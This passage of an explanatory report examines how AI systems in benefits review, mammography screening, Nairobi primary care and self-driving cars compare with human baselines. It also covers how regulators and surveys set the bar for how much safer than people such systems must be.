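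Of the 27 jurisdictions that started with error rates of 6% or above, 19 fell below 6% when people reviewed only the AI's flags. Massachusetts was still at or above 6% when its reviewers ran out of errors that the AI could detect. Having people search the cases that a statistical model rated riskiest brought 25 jurisdictions below the threshold, and combining the two methods brought 26 below it. Where both the combination and the risk model alone succeeded, the risk model alone typically took about seven times as much staff time.

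The cost advantage held under many changes to the assumptions, but the results for AI flags alone did not. The flags worked in anywhere from 14 to all 27 jurisdictions, depending on which errors Chohlas-Wood assumed the AI could see. The public data also leave out households that should have received nothing, so the starting error rates were usually a few points below the official ones, which makes the threshold easier to reach. Chohlas-Wood says nobody yet knows how well AI finds these errors. The 80% for human reviewers is also a guess, and reviewers who tire of false flags could do much worse.

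### Breast screening in Sweden

Researchers can avoid guessing catch rates and error correlations by running the whole process with and without AI and counting the mistakes that get through. The best example is MASAI, a trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. From April 2021 to December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a process in which software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

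To count misses, the trial used interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due, or within two years if it was the woman's last. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the results:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
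| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, although AusDoc's headline presented the top row as a 12% cut. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI was not more than 20% worse, and it narrowly did. Earlier results from the trial had shown that AI also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

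Interval cancers are an imperfect measure of misses, because many of them weren't visible at the time of the mammogram. Estimates in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* suggest that radiologists could have spotted only 20% to 30% of them. Even a perfect reader could therefore have lowered the control group's rate only from 1.76 to between 1.2 and 1.4. If the fall to 1.55 is real, AI prevented roughly half of the misses anyone could have prevented, though the trial would have needed many more women to show this.

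The share of cancers found at screening can rise because screening finds more cancers, even if just as many turn up afterwards. So the rise from 73.8% with double reading to 80.5% with AI is weaker proof than it looks, though chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. The published rates imply that screening with AI found roughly 340 cancers and double reading about 260, while interval cancers fell only from about 93 to 82. Most of the 80 extra cancers therefore wouldn't have appeared as interval cancers. Radiologists might have found some of them at the next screening, when they would have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused any trouble.

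The trial measures the effect of misplaced trust without requiring an estimate of φ. If a low score had made the single radiologist careless, the missed cancers would have shown up as extra interval cancers, and the results rule out a large increase in those. The trial also used a demanding human baseline. The replacement baseline is probably easier to beat in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

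### Clinics in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a program called AI Consult to check the work of its staff. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. The program, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o in the first study, reads the officer's notes in the background during each visit. It shows a green tick if nothing seems wrong, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, which the officer can ignore, and a red warning for serious ones, which the officer must acknowledge before going on.

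*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how much the tool's design affected whether officers used its advice. An earlier version worked only when the officer clicked a button, which they did in only about 60% of visits. The team then considered running the check when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and didn't want to take it back. Early versions also gave red warnings too often for gaps in the patient's history, so the team made the warnings less strict.

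Korom and colleagues, some of whom worked for Penda or OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the program. Independent doctors who read a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. Their figures imply that officers without AI made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits. Yet only 4.3% of those officers' patients said in a follow-up call that they weren't feeling better, compared with 3.8% in the AI group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of these patients had infections that would have cleared up anyway. Most diagnostic errors in a clinic like this do no lasting harm, even if nobody catches them.

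A randomised trial then tested whether the program helps patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the program from April to July 2025 and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

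Michigan Public (2026) reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although before adjustment failures were slightly more common in the AI group. The adjustment reversed the direction because the two groups of officers worked in different places. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If some clinics treat sicker patients, the unadjusted percentages partly reflect differences between clinics. Adjusting for this is right, but a result that changes direction after adjustment and could still be due to chance is weak evidence of a benefit.

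The panel of Kenyan family doctors who graded 2,000 of the notes gave better marks to the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans. They judged what the officers wrote down, so a program that prompts officers to write fuller notes could improve the marks more than the care. The trial found no clear improvement in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in how officers handled high blood pressure and malnutrition.

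The panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings. It considered 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought their decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 72% of cases. Officers are right to ignore a bad warning, and some may have known things about the patient that weren't in the notes. But so few warnings were bad that most of the missed benefit must have come from good advice that officers followed only in part or not at all.

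Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told Michigan Public that treatment failures are "just too rare in primary care" to show a benefit. A trial would need about 139,000 people, roughly 15 times as many as this one analysed. Few clinics could run a trial that large every time a new model came out.

Researchers can get an answer from fewer patients by counting all the errors that get past every check, whether or not they cause harm. *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention* (1998), a study of whether hospitals make fewer drug errors when doctors order by computer, counted serious medication errors that nobody stopped before they reached the patient. In the 1993 Boston data, 243 errors got through and 87 of them caused an injury, so counting them all gives nearly three times as many events to compare.

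## How much better than people must an AI system be?

Researchers can measure how often people crash cars or misread X-rays, but someone still has to decide how well a machine must do. Whether to allow a machine that does no better than people, or insist on one that makes a tenth as many mistakes, depends on who bears the risk and what would happen without the machine. Lawmakers have had to decide this for driving, and they have mostly chosen a standard above the average driver but well short of perfection.

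### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to publish principles for judging whether a car can safely drive itself. The principles must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without such cars.

The average driver is a lower bar, because the average includes people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at their phones. If *s* is the share of miles driven by impaired people, then

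average crash rate = *s* × impaired rate + (1 − *s*) × careful rate

Suppose, for illustration, that impaired drivers cover 5% of all miles, careful drivers cover the rest, and impaired drivers crash ten times as often per mile. The average crash rate is then 1.45 times the careful rate, so a car as safe as a careful driver would have 31% fewer crashes than the average. The British bar is above the average, but the size of the gap is unknown without mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers.

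The government has since started to put the standard into practice. In *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on ten draft principles, the Department for Transport proposed requiring safety "equivalent to" that of careful and competent drivers, although the Act also allows a higher standard. It argued that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that a stricter one would delay cars that should make the roads safer. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard was unambitious for machines that never get tired.

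The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer crashes than human drivers have, partly because British trials will for years be too small to show whether vehicles meet one. A driverless fleet would have to cover about 135 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate was lower than the American rate.

The draft principles therefore describe behaviour, such as obeying the Highway Code and anticipating hazards. Officials reason that cars will be as safe as careful drivers if they behave like them. That is plausible, but examiners know the mistakes people make, and a car could pass all their tests and still fail in a way no person would. The Act also requires annual monitoring, which should reveal such failures, but only once the cars are on the road.

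Under one of the principles, any comparison with people should use similar places and British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow the rules. Waymo's American results don't meet those conditions. Road deaths per mile are much lower in Britain than in the United States, so a car slightly safer than the average American driver could be more dangerous than the average British one. The London Assembly also doubts that safety results from American cities will carry over to London's streets (*Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?*, 2026). The consultation closed in September 2026. The law firm CMS expects the Act to be fully in force in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

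### The United Nations' model driver

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 kilometres per hour on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists. Such a system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To help decide which collisions are preventable, the regulation provides two mathematical models of a competent and careful driver. The system should avoid any crash that the modelled driver would have avoided.

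One of the models reacts as follows when a car in the next lane cuts in:

1. It notices the other car once that car has moved more than 37.5 centimetres from the centre of its lane.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. It brakes only if the cars would otherwise collide within 2 seconds.
4. The braking reaches full force, 7.6 metres per second squared, after 0.6 seconds.

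Suppose a car travelling at 80 kilometres per hour cuts in front of one travelling at 130. The model driver avoids a collision if the gap is more than about 33 metres when it detects the other car. A driver who reacted half a second later would need about 40 metres. A crash that began with a gap of 36 metres would therefore count as preventable under the first standard but not the second, so how strict the standard is depends largely on the reaction time chosen.

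Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 near-crashes recorded in the cars of American volunteers. They removed the real driver's braking from each recording and simulated what the model would have done. The model described above crashed in three cases where the real driver had avoided a crash. The other model, which grades the danger continuously, usually braked much earlier than people did, and the researchers judged it overly careful.

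People had an advantage in this test because a near-crash is by definition a crash that the driver avoided. But only three of the 685 events from which the researchers drew their sample were crashes, so leaving out crashes probably explains little of the difference. The researchers also left out distracted drivers, which was fair because the models represent attentive ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that a system could match the first model and still have crashes that an ordinary attentive driver would avoid.

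On 24 June 2026 the UN adopted its first global rules for fully driverless cars, which take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules again require cars to be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver, but this time as a general concept. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers explain how they applied the concept, whether with a model driver or a list of behaviours, without presuming either approach to be better. Manufacturers would then choose their own human baseline, and how strict it was would depend on how closely the authorities questioned that choice.

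### How safe people say they want machines to be

The public seems to want more than a careful human driver. In the first of three studies in *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021), half of 1,745 Americans said how much safer than the average driver a self-driving taxi would have to be before they would ride in it. The other half answered the same question about a human Uber or Lyft driver. Only 11% of those asked about self-driving taxis would have accepted one that was 10% safer than average. Everyone also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if all drivers drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%.

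Shariff and colleagues say people demand so much safety partly because most think they drive better than average. Someone who expects to have a third as many accidents as other people would see little benefit in a car only 10% safer than the average driver. People who rated their own driving more highly did demand safer cars.

The 66% doesn't prove overconfidence by itself. In the earlier example, every careful driver is safer than average because a few dangerous drivers raise the average risk. The second study, with 896 people, avoided this problem by asking people what percentage of drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76%, which is too high, because only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver.

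The third study tested whether the overconfidence caused the high demands. Of 1,925 people recruited online, half first read that most people overrate themselves, with driving as one of the examples. Reading this lowered their average rating of their own driving from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They then accepted less safe human drivers, but their demands of self-driving cars did not clearly change. Across the whole study, people on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%. Overconfidence may therefore explain why people want a good taxi driver, but it doesn't explain why they demand more of a self-driving car.

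Shariff and colleagues attribute the extra demand to algorithm aversion, the reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does as well as a person. They also warn that people were answering questions about hypothetical cars and might behave differently with real ones. Whether people choose to ride in Waymo's taxis is better evidence of what they will accept than the number they pick on a survey slider.

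A much smaller survey found a similar gap in medicine. After software for diagnosing osteoarthritis in knee X-rays got its first patient wrong at a Copenhagen hospital, the surprised team wondered how many mistakes to allow. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a poll of 45 people at a radiology staff meeting, including radiologists and secretaries. On average, they would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from people and 6.8% from AI.

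Those averages leave out one person, who would have accepted an error rate of 30% from people and 80% from AI. Including that person raises the averages to about 11.7% and 8.4% and narrows the gap from 4.5 to 3.3 percentage points. Everyone also answered the question about people first, which may have affected their answer about AI.

Earlier research had found that people disagreed with experts on 10% to 14% of such X-rays, and that the software was wrong on 13%. The staff's limit for people was therefore close to the rate people achieve. Their limit for AI was about half the software's error rate, and human readers wouldn't have met it either.

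Specialists want high standards too. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 64% of respondents wanted AI that screens for disease to do better than the average specialist, and 80% wanted this of AI that only advises a specialist. The higher figure for advice is odd, because a specialist can reject bad advice. Perhaps respondents saw no use for an adviser that was only as good as they were, but a second reader that makes different mistakes can help even if it is less accurate.

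Other evidence suggests that the double standard depends on how researchers ask about it. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients with this eye condition ranked services that differed in several ways at once. The error rate and whether somebody checked the result mattered far more to them than whether a person or an AI made the decision. People may state a stricter limit for AI when asked for one, but care less about who makes the decision when they have to weigh that against accuracy.

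### Arguments for a stricter bar

People's preference for holding AI to a stricter standard doesn't show that the standard is justified. One argument for it is that an AI system could repeat the same fault across many cases. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, two women pointed out that a radiologist might miss a few cancers in a day, while a systematic fault in AI could be catastrophic.

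A lower average error rate is a poor defence against widespread failure. A system can make 90% fewer mistakes than people for years and then fail everywhere after a bad update. Releasing each new version to a few hospitals or cars first, and being able to withdraw it quickly, would limit the damage more directly.

Uncertainty is a better reason to ask for a margin. Suppose human drivers would have had 20 crashes over the miles covered in a trial. A machine exactly as safe as people would have 13 or fewer about one time in 15 by luck, so a regulator who wants 95% confidence that the machine is safer needs to see 12 or fewer, 40% below the human figure. In a trial ten times larger, 176 crashes instead of 200 would be enough, or 12% below. A small trial therefore needs to show a much bigger advantage to give the regulator the same confidence.

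Another argument for a stricter bar is that nobody knows whom to blame when a machine causes harm. The law can solve this problem directly by naming who is responsible, whereas a stricter bar would only reduce the number of victims who face it. The law firm Ashfords writes in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* that, under the British Act, people aren't responsible for how the car drives while it is in self-driving mode. A regulated company must make sure the car keeps meeting the standard.

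The most serious argument is that a machine can reduce total harm while hurting people who would otherwise have been safe. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people preferred a vaccine that failed 2% of the time to one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. The second vaccine would leave about half as many people unprotected or harmed, but it would directly harm a few of them.

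Almost any safety measure harms a few people who would have escaped without it, so a ban on new victims would rule out many useful measures. A more reasonable test is whether an identifiable group ends up worse off. The draft British principles include the condition that self-driving cars should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users.

Careful drivers could be such a group. The table continues the earlier example, with a car that is 10% safer than the average driver:

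| Who was driving before | Crash rate before | Crash rate with the car | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful drivers (95% of miles) | 1.0 | 1.3 | About 30% higher |
| Impaired drivers (5% of miles) | 10.0 | 1.3 | 87% lower |
| Everyone | 1.45 | 1.3 | 10% lower |

If everyone switched, there would be fewer crashes, but careful drivers would be in more danger from their own cars than before. If only careful drivers switched, there would be more crashes. The replacement baseline matters more than the average here, because total crashes fall only if impaired people would have driven at least 3.4% of the miles the car replaces. So when nobody can control who switches, the careful driver is a better bar than the average driver.

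### The cost of waiting

The main argument against a strict bar is that people die while everyone waits for a better machine. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a study of this by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, who compared 500 possible futures for American roads. In one, consumers can buy self-driving cars from 2020, when the cars are 10% safer than the average driver. By 2035 the cars are about 90% safer. In another, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive only in 2040:

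| | Early introduction | Waiting for near-perfection |
|---|---|---|
| First sold | 2020 | 2040 |
| Years until the cars drive 80% of miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 futures, and in the short run in most of them.

The 10% advantage has little to do with the 520,000 extra lives. The number of lives that the cars save in a year is

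road deaths × share of miles that the cars drive × reduction in the death rate

About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If self-driving cars 10% safer than human drivers had driven 5% of the miles, about 185 fewer people would have died. Nearly all the benefit comes later, when the cars are much safer and much more common. The case for selling them early therefore depends on the assumption that early sales make the cars improve and spread sooner.

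RAND says that its model predicts neither of these and only works out what follows from the user's assumptions. If developers could make the cars nearly perfect using small fleets, far fewer people would die because of a delayed launch. Waymo's record suggests that this is at least partly possible, since its cars had a far lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers while driving only a tiny share of American miles. Consumers might also refuse to buy the early cars. If only about a tenth of people would ride in a car that is 10% safer, as Shariff and colleagues found, people could use the cars far less after an early launch than RAND assumed.

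Kalra thought the right bar for selling self-driving cars was probably somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. If cars only slightly better than average went on sale, a crash could cause such a backlash that the whole industry stopped, which might lead to the most deaths of all. RAND discloses that her husband was co-founder and president of a self-driving company, and says that this had no influence on the work. The model's assumptions are a better reason for caution about its numbers than his job is.

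The argument for deploying a machine before it is perfect becomes much stronger once it is clearly better than people. If self-driving cars covered 5% of miles and cut deaths on those miles by 80%, they would save about 1,500 people a year at the 2016 death toll, eight times as many as if they cut deaths by 10%. Delaying the safer cars until they were perfect would be very hard to defend, but delaying the less safe ones would do little harm if developers used the time to improve them.

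The required accuracy can even be below the human level. Lenskjold and colleagues ask whether a slightly less accurate system would be worth having if it relieved overworked radiologists. Suppose software misreads 13% of 1,000 knee X-rays, and radiologists would have misread 12%. The software makes 10 more mistakes, none of them life-threatening. If the radiologists spend the time they save on scans for cancer, patients as a whole could easily be better off, but a hospital would have to measure both the harm and the benefit to know.

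### When no person does the task

Some systems do things that no person does, so regulators have no human error rate to copy. Even rules that refer to a human driver include requirements for such things. The draft British principles would require self-driving cars to stay within the limits of what they were designed to do and to have a plan for when they might exceed them. Under the UN lane-keeping regulation, a car that asks its driver to take over and gets no response must reduce the danger by itself, for instance by stopping. No human driver hands over control in this way, so the regulation specifies what the system must do.

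In other cases people could do the task, but not at the scale of the machine. For example, a hospital might use software to watch every patient's heartbeat all night, where nobody did so before. The hospital needs to know whether patients do better with the software than without it, and how much money and staff time it takes. Testing the software against a nurse reading the same heart traces would show only which is more skilled. If the software finds 20 emergencies a year that staff would have missed and raises 10,000 false alarms, there are 500 false alarms for each emergency it catches. At three minutes per alarm, that is 25 hours of nurses' time. Whether this is acceptable depends on how many of the 20 patients survive because of the alarm and on what else the nurses could have done with the time.

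The hardest cases are those where people can't tell whether the AI is right. Lenskjold and colleagues point out that AI may find patterns in X-rays that no radiologist has noticed. If radiologists' opinions are the reference standard, every such discovery counts as an error, and the AI can never score better than the people it learned from. Researchers can instead check what happened to the patients later, as the Swedish screening trial did with cancers that appeared after a clear mammogram. For a slow disease such as osteoarthritis, that can take years, and until then nobody knows how often the AI is wrong.
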